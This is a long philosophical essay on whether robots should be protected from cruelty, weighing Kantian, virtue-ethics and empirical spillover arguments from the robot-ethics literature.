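# Which robots should be protected from cruelty, and should it depend on how human they seem?

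## What is cruelty to a robot, and what does it mean to anthropomorphise one?

In robot ethics and the study of human-robot interaction, cruelty to robots covers kicking, taunting and dismantling machines that, as far as anyone knows, feel nothing. It happens outside laboratories. Somebody in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot. A drunk man in a Californian car park assaulted a K5 security robot, and people kicked and obstructed Robovie, a robot that worked in schools, shopping malls and railway stations. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) mention all these cases in *The morality of abusing a robot*. They assume that robots cannot feel pain but add that hurting one may still be immoral.

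Whether the law should protect robots from cruelty, and which robots it should protect, is a newer question. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked people in the United States about eleven possible rights for robots and AI programs. Respondents favoured only protection from cruel treatment and rejected the other ten. The idea for this protection came from the robot ethicist Kate Darling, who had proposed extending laws like those that protect animals to social robots (robots with bodies, built to interact with people through social cues). Lima and colleagues left for future work the question of whether all robots should have this protection or only those that society anthropomorphises, that is, credits with human qualities such as feelings or intentions. The answer depends on what counts as cruelty when the target may feel nothing,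 and on whether "anthropomorphised" describes the machine or how people see it.

Four examples illustrate the difficulty. In the first, a person tears the legs off a faceless six-legged robot, one by one. In the second, people repeatedly kick a two-legged robot over. In the third, people strike, shove and taunt a humanoid robot, a Unitree G1. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used videos of these three in an experiment. In the fourth, a user spends an evening insulting a chatbot. A chatbot is not strictly a robot, since it has no body, but people can still insult it, and Lima and colleagues asked about AI programs too.

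### Damage, abuse and cruelty

Tearing the legs off the six-legged machine damages it, and if it belongs to somebody else, the damage wrongs the owner. Some participants in the experiment pointed out that property law already deals with this. But owners can consent to the damage or do it themselves. In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, Sparrow (2020) imagines a man who buys a lifelike robot dog in order to beat it, and who finally "kills" it with a baseball bat after it has cowered and cried. The man owns the dog, so no owner is wronged, yet Sparrow finds it hard not to think that he is doing something reprehensible. Insulting the chatbot does not even cause damage.

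So critics of such conduct must have something other than damage in mind. A scrapyard press that flattens the humanoid does far more damage than any kick, but nobody would call it abuse. Yang and colleagues define robot abuse as actions against robots that resemble one human's aggression against another, a definition that requires neither damage nor a victim who feels. In February 2015 the American company Boston Dynamics published a video in which employees kicked Spot, a four-legged robot, to show that it could regain its balance. Spot stayed on its feet, but many viewers called the kicks abusive, and the company has since added a disclaimer to its videos to assure viewers that such treatment does not harm or irritate the robot.

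Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021), in *Pay Them No Mind*, separate bullying from vandalism. People who bully a robot appear to want a social exchange with it, though a nasty one, and bullying makes sense only if the bully thinks the target can feel intimidated or humiliated. Taunting the humanoid fits that description, but breaking off the six-legged robot's legs to see whether it can still walk does not. Keijsers and colleagues note that seeing a mind in a robot should strengthen its claim to decent treatment, but also makes it worth bullying to a bully.

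"Cruelty" is harder to apply to robots than "damage" or "abuse". Nell (2006), in *Cruelty's rewards*, defined it as deliberately causing bodily or mental pain to other living creatures, sometimes with indifference but often with delight. If that is right, nobody can be cruel to any of the four machines, though someone could attempt it. The word "living" would rule out cruelty even to a robot that did feel pain, but this seems to be an unintended result of writing the definition with people and animals in mind.

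People disagree about whether a robot can be treated cruelly. After watching a robot being beaten, one participant in a study by Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, wrote: "It seemed cruel, although it is still a machine, without feelings". Another, who had seen the six-legged robot lose its legs, reserved the word for the bad treatment of living beings. Neither is misusing the word, because "cruel" can describe people as well as acts. Mayes, in *Naturalizing Cruelty*, cites the philosopher John Kekes, who holds that a cruel act is the kind of act a cruel agent would perform. If Kekes is right, whether the man with the baseball bat acted cruelly depends more on what he enjoys than on what the robot dog felt.

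Mayes goes further and proposes, for scientific purposes, to define cruelty as a creature's disposition to be rewarded by the perception of injury. The perception can be mistaken, since the reward comes whether or not any injury took place. This brings robots closer to the definition but does not clearly include them. Mayes limits injury, for now, to harm done to living things, and requires the perceiver to believe the signs of injury are real, which excludes films and daydreams. Someone who believes that the two-legged robot suffers when it falls, and enjoys that, would seem to qualify, while someone who enjoys the fall knowing that the robot feels nothing is more like a person laughing at a violent cartoon.

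Mayes also imagines two brothers who both love hurting people. Cyrus would not bother if his victims did not suffer, while Seth enjoys himself most when he does not think about what they feel. Mayes counts both as cruel. Cyrus would have no interest in hurting a robot that everyone knew to be insentient, but Seth might enjoy it.

One can also object to applying the vocabulary of cruelty to robots at all. Laws against cruelty developed around animals, and comparing social robots to animals is one of the most common ways of thinking about them. In *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) argue that this comparison misleads people about the moral status of humanoid robots, about legal liability, and about how the treatment of robots affects the way people treat one another. Their objection does not apply to the term "robot abuse", which only describes conduct.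 But calling the conduct cruel adds a claim, either that the robot suffers or that the abuser feels a certain kind of pleasure or indifference, and that claim needs its own support.

### Looking human, being seen as human, and being sentient

"Anthropomorphised", like "cruel", is hard to define. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite a review of 57 studies from 2000 to 2020 that found seven definitions of anthropomorphism, though most often the researchers gave none. Some used the word for the robot's physical shape, others for what people attribute to it. Axelsson and Shevlin propose separating the two by who is responsible. Designers are responsible for anthropomimesis, which means giving a robot human-like features that could be checked off a list, such as a nose, eyelashes or two arms. Anthropomorphism happens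 in the observer, who perceives human qualities whether or not anyone designed them in.

Human-like design encourages anthropomorphism, even without a body. For chatbots, *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) lists names, avatars, emojis, a style of speech and the indicator that shows the chatbot is "typing". By this measure, the chatbot may have more human-like design than the six-legged robot, which has a body but no face or voice.

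But people can also anthropomorphise a robot that doesn't look human. The Veterinarian's *Vet Ethics* retells the story of a mine-clearing robot modelled on a stick insect. It lost a leg each time it stepped on a mine and carried on with the rest, until a colonel, unable to bear the sight of it dragging itself along on its last leg, called the test inhumane. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment by the psychologists Heider and Simmel, in which people watched triangles and circles move about a screen and saw pursuit, conflict and fear in the movement alone. *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) suggests that people may also anthropomorphise a robot more when they see someone abuse it. If so, a rule that protects only anthropomorphised robots might not cover some robots until someone had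 already started to abuse them.

People also differ in how much they anthropomorphise. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that almost 68% of users found a chatbot somewhat or completely humanlike, while 25% found that it acted like a machine, and that average scores varied between countries. Earlier research, which *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) summarises, links anthropomorphism to loneliness and to the wish to make sense of a robot's behaviour. It also suggests that children and younger adults anthropomorphise more than older adults do, although among the chatbot users the tendency rose with age before declining. *Who Sees Human?* presents a measure of stable individual differences in anthropomorphism, and people's scores on it predict how much moral care they extend to an agent. Because only some people anthropomorphise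 a given robot, a rule based on anthropomorphism would have to specify how many people must do so.

Keijsers and colleagues favour an account in which people first respond to a robot quickly and automatically, as though it had a mind, and may then correct that response through slower reflection. This would explain how the participant could find the beating cruel while denying that the machine had feelings. Whether that person anthropomorphised the robot depends on which of the two responses counts, and the question that Lima and colleagues raised does not settle this.

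Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is a separate matter. It would be a property of the machine itself, which neither a designer's choice of face nor an onlooker's sympathy can create. The humanoid has arms and legs and wins sympathy, but neither is evidence that a shove hurts it. A sentient machine, if engineers ever built one, might be a grey box that people ignored. People also make mistakes about minds in cases that don't involve machines. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) point out that people can differ enormously over the mind of the same entity, such as a fetus or a patient in a persistent vegetative state, and that their perceptions can contradict the biological evidence.

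### Minds, moral status and duties

Psychologists use the term mind perception for judging how far something can think and feel, whether or not the judgement is right. A woman who sees her dog limp and concludes that its paw hurts is perceiving a mind. The capacities that people attribute fall roughly into two groups: agency, such as planning, self-control and communication, and experience, such as pain, pleasure and hunger. Freire and colleagues warn that attributing agency to something does not necessarily mean attributing experience to it. Someone may think a chatbot plans very well and still doubt that it feels anything when insulted. Keijsers and colleagues cite evidence that people who are about to hurt another person first come to see the victim as slightly less able to think and feel, which excuses them from treating the victim morally. People may likewise form a low estimate of a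 robot's mind because it excuses mistreating the robot, even if the estimate happens to be true.

Something has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, however people perceive it, so that others can wrong it. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, whereas kicking a garden chair may wrong its owner but not the chair itself. Many people would explain the difference by saying that the dog is sentient and can therefore suffer, unlike the chair.

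Duties divide the same way. The duty not to kick a dog, because the kick would hurt it, is a direct duty, owed to the being that would be harmed. The duty not to scratch a neighbour's car is indirect, since it concerns the car but is owed to the neighbour. Immanuel Kant thought that all duties about animals were indirect. As Sparrow recounts the argument, animals lack reason and so cannot be wronged, but cruelty to them is still wrong because anyone unmoved by an animal's pain will probably treat other human beings worse too. Most people today would disagree about dogs, but the argument shows that a robot could be protected without having moral status. Lawmakers could ban tearing the legs off robots without supposing that they owed the robots anything.

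There are four grounds for protecting robots from cruelty, and they apply to different robots. The first is that people who get used to abusing robots may go on to mistreat animals or one another. The second is that taking pleasure in the abuse may be a vice, even in someone who never goes on to hurt anybody. The third is that abuse would wrong the robot itself if it could suffer, whatever it looked like. The fourth is that a robot may have a relationship with people, as a companion or almost a member of the household, and some hold that this gives others a reason to treat it decently, whether or not it feels anything.

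## Does cruelty to robots lead to cruelty to people and animals?

The worry that people who abuse robots may go on to mistreat people or animals comes from Kant's argument about cruelty to animals. The best-known version is in his *Lectures on Ethics*, which survive as his students' notes. Kant describes a man whose dog has served him faithfully but is now too old to work. Kant thinks the man would violate no duty to the dog by shooting it, because a dog cannot judge. But the man would damage the humane feelings he owes to other people, since "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Kant pointed to William Hogarth's 1751 series of engravings, in which a child torments animals, then as a man drives his cart over a child, and finally commits murder. According to *Brutalisation Argument*, by the German bioethics centre DRZE, the same reasoning lay behind early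 laws to protect animals.

Kant said that people who experiment on live animals act cruelly but that their aim can justify it, whereas nothing justifies cruelty for sport. By that standard, the Boston Dynamics employees who kicked Spot to test its balance resemble the experimenters, unlike Sparrow's man with the baseball bat. Kant also thought that tender feelings towards animals develop humane feelings towards people, and he praised Leibniz for putting a worm he had been examining back on its leaf.

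In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant argued that cruelty to animals dulls a person's compassion and so weakens a natural disposition that helps people treat one another morally. He therefore made kindness to animals a duty that people owe to themselves. Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, concludes that the charge of dubious psychology applies only to Kant's earlier lectures, because the duty in the book holds even if no third party is harmed. This seems only partly right, because Kant still supports the duty by claiming that cruelty dulls compassion, and that claim could be false. Whether cruelty would be wrong even without this effect is a question about character that needs a different argument.

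Kant's argument about animals may not apply to robots. He included animals because some of their acts resemble human acts and, in his view, arise from the same principles. A dog's loyalty may well have something in common with a servant's, but a robot dog cowers because it is programmed to. Kant gave other reasons for sparing lifeless things. He thought that people should not destroy what somebody else could use, and that anyone who likes to smash beautiful crystals weakens his own ability to love a thing without wanting to use it. Robots therefore belong with crystals and useful objects in Kant's classification. To extend his argument about animals to robots, one has to argue that seeming to be alive is enough.

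### Darling's argument

Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, took that step, in a paper that she revised for a book in 2016. She began from the observation that people project emotions onto social robots. Selinger, in *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots*, notes that she had in mind robots with human-like, animal-like or even basic lifelike features. The philosopher Tobias Flattery (2023), in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, quotes the central passage. Darling writes there that people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane, and that this reasoning "logically extends to the treatment of robotic companions". The moral argument behind her legal proposal has four steps:

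1. People see some robots as living things, even when they know that the robots are machines.
2. Cruelty to something that seems alive dulls the sympathy of those who commit it or watch it.
3. People whose sympathy has become dull treat other people, or animals, worse.
4. So there is a reason to forbid cruelty to the robots that people see as living things.

The conclusion also relies on a moral assumption, which Flattery states separately, that people ought to avoid doing things that would make them more likely to treat others badly. Few would deny this, so the dispute is about the psychology. Flattery's version is more cautious than the four steps because it concerns people who regularly treat robots badly, and a single kick would hardly reduce anyone's sympathy.

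The argument applies whether or not robots can feel. A robot qualifies for protection if people anthropomorphize it or, in the case of robot dogs and dinosaurs, see it as an animal. Human-like design matters only because it encourages people to see the robot that way. The mine-clearing robot that upset the colonel might therefore get some protection even though it looked like a stick insect, while a welding arm in a car factory gets none if nobody sees it as alive. Chatbots are a harder case. In *Robots are already with us*, in BBC Science Focus, Darling recalls that a man asked her whether a colleague's repeated abuse of the company's chatbot was a matter for the personnel department, and she told him that nobody knows.

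But people see the same robot differently, so we have to decide whose perception counts. If the danger is that abusers harden themselves, it should be the abuser's. Someone who sees only a machine has no sympathy to suppress when he kicks it, so kicking it cannot wear his sympathy down. Awkwardly, this means the argument applies best to people who feel uneasy about what they are doing, and hardly at all to those who feel nothing.

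If the danger is to onlookers, it matters how they perceive the robot and whether they are present. Sparrow's man could then beat his robot dog at home, provided that nobody saw or heard him. Mamak, whom Flattery cites, is concerned about public violence against robots and the discomfort it causes, and would not ban private violence. Yet Kant would have worried most about the man at home. The man bought the robot dog because it was lifelike, so he presumably sees it as alive in some sense while he beats it.

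Not all onlookers react as the argument predicts, either. Taeshik Gong of Hanyang University and colleagues studied customers who saw another customer mistreat a service robot. Van der Hoeven reports in *When Robots Are Mistreated* that some onlookers imitated the incivility and came to regard it as normal, while others felt empathy and behaved more kindly towards the robot. The imitators fit Darling's argument, but watching the abuse seems to have aroused the others' sympathy rather than dulled it. Gong suggests in *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* (Times Higher Education) that customers who get used to the mistreatment of robots may start to treat human staff worse, but this is a conjecture, not a finding of the study.

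### Does it matter that everyone knows robots feel nothing?

Johnson and Verdicchio reject the comparison between robots and animals mainly because animals suffer and robots do not. According to *Robots Should not be Treated Like Animals*, by the research group ViSmedia, they accept that both can attract human attachment, learn tasks, help people and harm them. But they think the difference in suffering outweighs these similarities.

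This does not answer Darling's argument, because she does not claim that robots have moral status. Kant's argument did not depend on the suffering of animals either, though he accepted that they suffered. Flattery argues that it depends on whether people perceive the victim as similar to themselves. Someone who kicks stray dogs despite their yelps may become less averse to causing pain in general, and kicking a robot that yelps may have the same effect.

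The philosopher Paula Sweeney, whose work Flattery discusses, has a better version of the objection, based on what people believe. People believe that a dog's yelp is caused by pain and that a robot's isn't. Someone who gets used to smashing robots therefore gets used to smashing things he believes are unfeeling, which is a different habit from hurting creatures he believes can feel.

Flattery replies that moral reactions depend much more on how a thing behaves than on what people believe about it. The viewers who objected when employees kicked Spot knew it was a robot. Flattery also agrees with Coghlan and colleagues (2019) that people can feel for a robot without believing it is alive or intelligent. So the first of the four steps should be read as a claim about reactions, and that claim is well supported.

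Evidence that people wince when somebody kicks a robot does not show that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people or animals. People may react to a robot as though it could suffer, suppress the reaction, and lose no sympathy for anyone else. Keijsers and colleagues describe an automatic response that people then correct, which allows for two outcomes. Someone who often corrects the response might weaken it, and would then respond less to people too. Or he might simply get better at correcting it for robots, as a surgeon presumably learns to cut without flinching but does not become more willing to hurt people. Darling's argument requires the first outcome, and the evidence of wincing cannot show which one occurs. The answer may also vary with age, since children are still forming their habits, and with the kind of robot. Beating a robot dog, for example, may affect how someone treats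 dogs but not how he treats people.

Flattery also considers an objection he draws from Sparrow's earlier work on sexual violence against robots. Sparrow thought that such acts could encourage the rape of women only if they represented it. If this holds for abuse generally, a person who smashes a robot without thinking of it as a stand-in for a human being runs no risk of becoming more violent as a result. Flattery replies that people may represent a living being without being aware of it, in which case Sparrow's condition is met. If they don't, he argues, the condition must be false, because people have moral reactions to robots anyway. But a moral reaction during the abuse isn't enough to show that the condition is false, because the condition concerns whether abuse affects later conduct.

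### Forbidding the abuse or changing the robots

Even if cruelty to robots made people crueller, that would not mean the law should forbid it. Danaher (2019), in *Are robots like animals?*, quotes Johnson and Verdicchio's alternative of restricting how robots are designed. Manufacturers could make robots look less human and leave out signs of suffering. Nobody can do that with animals, so this is one way the comparison between robots and animals is misleading.

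Danaher agrees that design could reduce the risk but doubts that it would be easy. People tend to anthropomorphise anything that seems to act for itself, which is close to what makes a machine a robot, so a strict rule against designs that invite this reaction might amount to a ban on robots. Many engineers also want to build human-like machines, and Danaher does not expect ethical arguments or regulation to stop them. A milder proposal is for robots to occasionally remind users that robots feel nothing. Danaher thinks this would need careful testing, and it may not work if Flattery is right that people keep reacting to a robot's cries even when they know it feels nothing.

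Flattery nevertheless reaches a conclusion close to Johnson and Verdicchio's. If the aim is to protect people, it makes little sense to create a new danger to them and then manage it by giving rights to the machines that cause it. Flattery therefore proposes that designers should, other things being equal, give robots as little appearance of sentience as possible. A transparent panel exposing the circuits would not be enough, since the robot could still cry out. The principle would allow exceptions, such as a lifelike robot that could provide otherwise impossible health care. It would not cover robot vacuum cleaners, which some owners treat as pets but which do little to provoke an involuntary reaction. For anyone who accepts Darling's argument, then, protecting human-like robots is a second-best policy for cases where there is a good reason to build them.

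The size of the effect also matters. Anderson, another defender of the Kantian argument whom Flattery quotes, would require people to treat robots respectfully if there were "any chance" that their behaviour towards one another might otherwise suffer. Flattery points out that similar reasoning could justify banning a third alcoholic drink or stressful jobs such as policing, but replies that everyone finds it difficult to decide how much morality to turn into law, and that only very lifelike robots would raise much concern. That is fair, but it means that a lawmaker would need to know roughly how much harm abusing robots causes, and whether a ban would prevent much of it.

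### What researchers have found about spillover

No study appears to have followed people who abuse robots over time to see whether they later treat people or animals worse. Flattery knew of no research showing a causal link between the two. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) lists a project at the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, on spillover (conduct or attitudes carrying over from robots to people or animals) from interactions with robots in Japan, but gives no results. The case for spillover therefore rests on comparisons with animal cruelty and video games, and on a few recent experiments in which nobody physically attacked the machines.

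Flattery considers animals the better comparison, because robots, like animals, have bodies. There is considerable evidence that people who are violent towards animals are more often violent towards people, but researchers have not established that the first causes the second. A lack of empathy could cause both, in which case stopping a boy from tormenting cats would not make him less dangerous to people. Flattery replies that continued abuse would probably entrench the lack of empathy. That may be true, but it is another causal claim that needs its own evidence.

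Johnson and Verdicchio also mention farmers and abattoir workers, who harm animals for a living and do not go on to attack people. Kant would have disagreed. He told his students that butchers and doctors could not sit on English juries because the sight of death had hardened them. Neither example is strong evidence for or against Darling's argument, which is about cruelty. Killing animals for food is a job, often done quickly and without pleasure. Even proof that cruelty to animals makes people violent would not show that cruelty to robots does, because tormenting a cat requires a person to override the knowledge that he is hurting it, and kicking a robot does not.

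In that respect video games are the closer comparison, since players know their victims feel nothing. The American Psychological Association's 2020 resolution on violent games, which Flattery quotes, associates playing them with more aggressive behaviour, feelings and thoughts, and with less empathy and helpfulness. A 2019 study by Dowsett and Jackson found no link with aggression. Nobody has shown conclusively that the games lead to real violence. Danaher adds that research on violent media often finds only weak effects, and that both researchers and funders favour certain conclusions.

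Flattery gives two reasons not to infer that abusing robots is harmless. No ethics board would approve an experiment that let players assault somebody, so researchers could easily miss a real effect on violence. And a robot in the room may provoke stronger reactions than a character on a screen. Both points are reasonable, but they only explain why evidence of harm might be missing. Judging by the games, any effect of robot abuse is more likely to be slightly ruder or less helpful behaviour than assault.

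For *How Human is AI?* (2026), researchers had participants express different emotions to ChatGPT, then write an email without AI to a subordinate who had admitted skipping a required test before a product launch. Participants who had blamed ChatGPT for poor work wrote emails with more negative emotion (an average score of 2.21) than those who had encouraged it to feel proud (1.38). The analysis covered about 150 people in four groups, and differences between the groups accounted for about 6% of the variation in scores.

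This experiment is the closest to a direct test of Darling's argument, but it is still an indirect one. Participants scolded a chatbot, which is milder than abuse, and wrote the email during the same study, so a passing bad mood could explain the result as well as a loss of sympathy could. The reported difference is also between people who blamed ChatGPT and people who praised it. If praising it made some people gentler, as it may have, the result supports Kant's remark about kindness more than his warning about cruelty.

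*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two much larger experiments, with 4,171 American adults in all. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat the other. Some believed their partner was human and others believed it was a bot, but a program always made the partner's choices. The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or copied the participant's last move (a strategy called tit for tat). Everyone then played with a new partner who really was human.

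In the first experiment, people who thought they had played with a bot cooperated less with their next partner, who was human. Their odds of cooperating were about half those of people who thought their earlier partner was human. Compared with people whose earlier partner had chosen at random, those whose partner had always defected cooperated less with the new partner from the third round on, and those whose partner had played tit for tat cooperated more from the start. Harrell and Traeger found no sign that these effects of the partner's behaviour depended on whether people believed it was a bot. The design may have enlarged the effects, because the new partner always came from the same condition, so wary players often met each other. The second experiment paired people without regard to their earlier condition, and Harrell and Traeger report spillover across the two experiments.

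These results weaken Sweeney's objection, because they suggest that people's dealings with machines affect their dealings with one another. They give much less support to a ban on cruelty. Kant claims that a person's own bad conduct does the damage, but Harrell and Traeger statistically controlled for how participants had behaved towards their first partner. Dealing with a bot reduced cooperation even when the bot had always cooperated. Harrell and Traeger also cite experiments in which people treated unfairly by an algorithm became less willing to punish an unfair human, but these don't test the effect of a person's own bad conduct either. If contact with machines makes people less cooperative regardless of how they treat the machines, a rule against kicking robots would do little to prevent it.

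### When human-like machines make people seem less human

*AI-induced dehumanization*, by Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill (2025), raises a different problem for Darling's argument. It reports that people who see human-like social and emotional abilities in a machine may come to see other people as less human. PsyPost describes five main experiments, some with humanoid robots and some with systems that have no body, such as customer service chatbots. In the first, one group of the 195 online participants watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas dancing energetically. According to *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, by the London School of Economics, people who saw robots behave emotionally were more likely to support inhumane working conditions, such as giving employees shakes instead of meals or housing them in capsule dormitories. In another study, people who had encountered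 an emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating their staff.

Kim and McGill propose that people's view of human beings shifts toward their view of the machine. If a machine can dance with feeling, having feelings may no longer seem to set people apart from machines. A further study supports this explanation. When the robots had extreme abilities that no human has, the effect reversed, and participants saw real people as more human.

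Nobody mistreated a robot in these experiments, and as far as the two summaries show, the experiments measured opinions about employers and choices between companies, not cruelty to anyone present. The findings therefore cannot show that Darling is wrong about abuse. Kicking a humanoid might even be worse when the line between people and machines has already blurred. But Darling assumes that people see some robots as living things, and argues that the danger lies in how people then treat those robots. Kim and McGill's results suggest that seeing a machine as human-like can itself do harm, even among people who would never abuse one.

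Kindness to robots would not remove that harm, and laws that treated humanoids somewhat like people might add to it by making robots and people seem more alike. LSE recommends that companies stress how AI differs from people, draw attention to its non-human abilities, and remind customers when they are dealing with a real person. If these measures worked, people would anthropomorphise machines less, and fewer robots would qualify for protection under Darling's argument. Abusers would also have less sympathy to suppress. Kim and McGill's findings and Flattery's principle both support building fewer machines that seem to feel, rather than building them and then punishing people who hurt them.

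## Is it wrong to be cruel to a robot if nobody is harmed?

Suppose a man owns a humanoid robot like the Unitree G1 and beats it most evenings, alone at home, because he enjoys it. The robot feels nothing, he can afford the repairs, and nobody ever finds out. He never harms a person or an animal, so Kant's worry that cruelty hardens people does not apply. If the beatings are still wrong, it must be because of what they show about him, what they mean, or how other people would feel about them.

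### What the beatings show about the owner

Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, would judge the beating of a robot by the character it comes from rather than by its consequences. Sparrow argues that character consists partly of thoughts, emotions and fantasies, so a man's pleasure in "torturing" a robot can be enough to show that he is cruel, however he treats people afterwards. Some participants in the experiment by Yang and colleagues reasoned similarly and called it a moral failing to bully something that cannot fight back.

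Sparrow also imagines a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black. The man speaks politely to the white one but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Sparrow suspects that many people would call this racist and wrong, and their reason could hardly be that the treatment hurts the robot.

How often an owner is cruel to a robot matters. Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, Rape, and Representation*, points out that character traits show only over time, in what people tend to do. We can tell little about a man's character from one kick after a bad day, but more if he beats a robot most evenings.

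However, if the beatings only reveal that the owner is cruel, they are evidence of something bad but not bad themselves. He would be just as cruel if he sold the robot. Showing that the beatings are wrong requires the stronger claim that cruelty consists partly in enjoying suffering, even imaginary suffering, so that he is being cruel while he beats the robot. Sparrow's view that feelings and fantasies are part of a vice supports this claim.

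The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, doubts that character can matter apart from all consequences. He imagines a totally isolated agent who cannot affect the world, and asks whether it would make sense to call that agent virtuous. The robot's owner, however, lives among people he could hurt. A disposition to hurt them would be a vice even if he never acted on it, just as a coward who never faces danger is still a coward. But the owner may not be disposed to hurt anyone. Perhaps he would stop at once, horrified, if he learned that the robot could feel the blows. In that case his cruelty is only a taste for imaginary suffering, which is a much smaller fault than the word "cruelty" usually suggests.

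### Can people be cruel to robots but not kind to them?

Sparrow thinks people can show real vices in how they treat robots, but not real virtues. He would criticise the man who beats his humanoid, but he sees nothing to admire in a neighbour who pats her robot dog every day, takes it for "walks" and speaks to it kindly. If Sparrow is right, people have a reason not to be cruel to robots but no similar reason to be kind to them.

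Sparrow bases part of his explanation on failed attempts. Most people think attempted murder is nearly as bad as murder, even if the attempt was hopelessly incompetent. A failed attempt to help someone is worth much less than a successful one, and if it was hopeless enough, we start to doubt that the person really meant to help. Cruelty to a robot always fails, because the robot cannot suffer, but according to Sparrow it still expresses a cruel disposition. Kindness to a robot also fails, and failure reduces its goodness more than it reduces the badness of cruelty.

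Sparrow admits that this would make kindness to robots less admirable but not worthless. He therefore adds that virtue requires what Aristotle called practical wisdom, which includes knowing what is worth pursuing and how the world works. Someone with practical wisdom would know that a robot dog gets nothing out of a walk. A person can be vicious without understanding the world so well. Sparrow allows that a person who winces when somebody kicks a robot dog may do so out of concern for real dogs, which is evidence of kindness, and that a person who reasonably mistakes a robot for an animal may be genuinely kind to it.

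The comparison with attempted murder does not fit the owner very well. An attempted murderer believes that his victim can die, whereas the owner knows that the robot cannot suffer. He is more like someone who stabs a shop-window dummy than someone whose gun jams. So Sparrow has to rely on the claim that it is vicious to enjoy a representation of suffering. But then enjoying a representation of care might also be at least slightly good. He replies that people who seek out such experiences mistake the representation for the real thing or substitute it for the real thing. That may be true of some people, but the neighbour could know exactly what her robot dog is.

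Coeckelbergh argues that vice requires knowledge too. To do wrong deliberately, a person has to know something about the thing he wants to harm and know that harming it is wrong. If ignorance can excuse vice as well as prevent virtue, the asymmetry between them disappears. Coeckelbergh also suggests that people could practise kindness on robots, as pilots practise in a flight simulator. Sparrow could accept this, since his claim that patting a robot is not itself kind leaves open whether doing so could make someone kinder.

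Sparrow had not tested how many people shared his intuition when he published the argument. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) tested this with 146 adults in the United States in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. Each participant read four short stories about people treating robots well or badly, and rated how virtuous the person was and how permissible the act was. All four stories showed behaviour at the same level, one of ten ranging from very bad to very good. Wang and colleagues report that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

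Wang and colleagues base this on the finding that a cubic curve, which they describe as symmetrical, fitted the ratings best. But every cubic curve is symmetrical about some point, so this shows little. A more telling result is that a curve with a single bend, roughly what Sparrow's hypothesis predicts, fitted hardly better than a straight line. For ratings of courage, it accounted for 49.2% of the variation, compared with 48.9% for the line. The evidence is still weak, because answers to the three questions about permissibility did not agree well (their reliability was 0.288, and researchers usually want at least 0.7).

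Sparrow can reply that he was describing how people should judge, not how they do. But his argument started from an intuition he believed was reasonably widespread, and it is somewhat weaker if most people do not share that intuition. None of this supports the owner, because the participants condemned cruelty to robots and also praised kindness.

### Vice as a social habit

In other work, Coeckelbergh objects that virtue ethicists tend to treat character as belonging to one person alone. He uses the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a practice, a cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as caring for the sick. He also draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that people absorb habits, including ways of moving, from their surroundings without deciding to. A child who kicks a robot may have learned to do so at home, at school or at a football club.

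Coeckelbergh concludes that there is no such thing as a private vice. The owner beats his robot alone, but he learned from others how to beat someone, and perhaps also whom he could get away with beating. Changing the social environment he learned from might therefore do more good than blaming him, although Coeckelbergh still holds individuals responsible. Learning from others may explain how the owner came to enjoy the beatings, but it doesn't explain why they are wrong, since people learn good habits from others too.

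Coeckelbergh also argues that robots can have indirect moral standing, which means that people should treat a robot with consideration because of the human beings involved with it. He gives four conditions, any of which is enough:

- People would regard someone who mistreated the robot as a bad person.
- Somebody has become attached to the robot.
- The robot is a partner in worthwhile play or work.
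- There is serious doubt about whether the robot has moral status of its own.

A robot that comforts a patient meets the condition about attachment, so other people should not hit it. In this example, nobody is fond of the owner's humanoid, works with it, or doubts that it is insentient. The only condition it could meet is the one about what people would think of the owner, which can apply even if nobody sees him beat it. But if people would think him bad because beating a robot is wrong, their opinion cannot also be what makes it wrong. If they would think him bad because he enjoys imaginary suffering, that is Sparrow's argument again.

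Coeckelbergh recognises the danger that morality will depend on whatever people happen to feel. He replies that people learn from moral experience, as they did when they came to treat dogs better than Kant's contemporaries had. But they presumably did so largely because they took dogs' suffering more seriously, and nobody could learn the same thing about a robot that does not suffer.

### What the beatings express

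Sparrow separately argues that sexual violence against robots shaped like women would express contempt for women, even if it never led to the rape of a woman. The same reasoning could apply to beating a humanoid, since it represents beating a human being. Sparrow would say this holds even if the owner sees the robot as just a machine, because one person cannot decide what an act represents, any more than one speaker can decide what a word means. What the act represents depends on how members of the community would understand it if they saw or heard about it.

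If the robot looks like nobody in particular, it is hard to say what the beatings express. Contempt for all humanity is a vague message, and most people might just see a man losing his temper. The argument is stronger if the robot resembles a particular person or group. Sparrow (2023), in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, says that someone who treated "male" robots well and "female" robots badly would look obviously sexist. He also asks readers to imagine finding a former partner laughing gleefully while beating a robot made to look like the reader.

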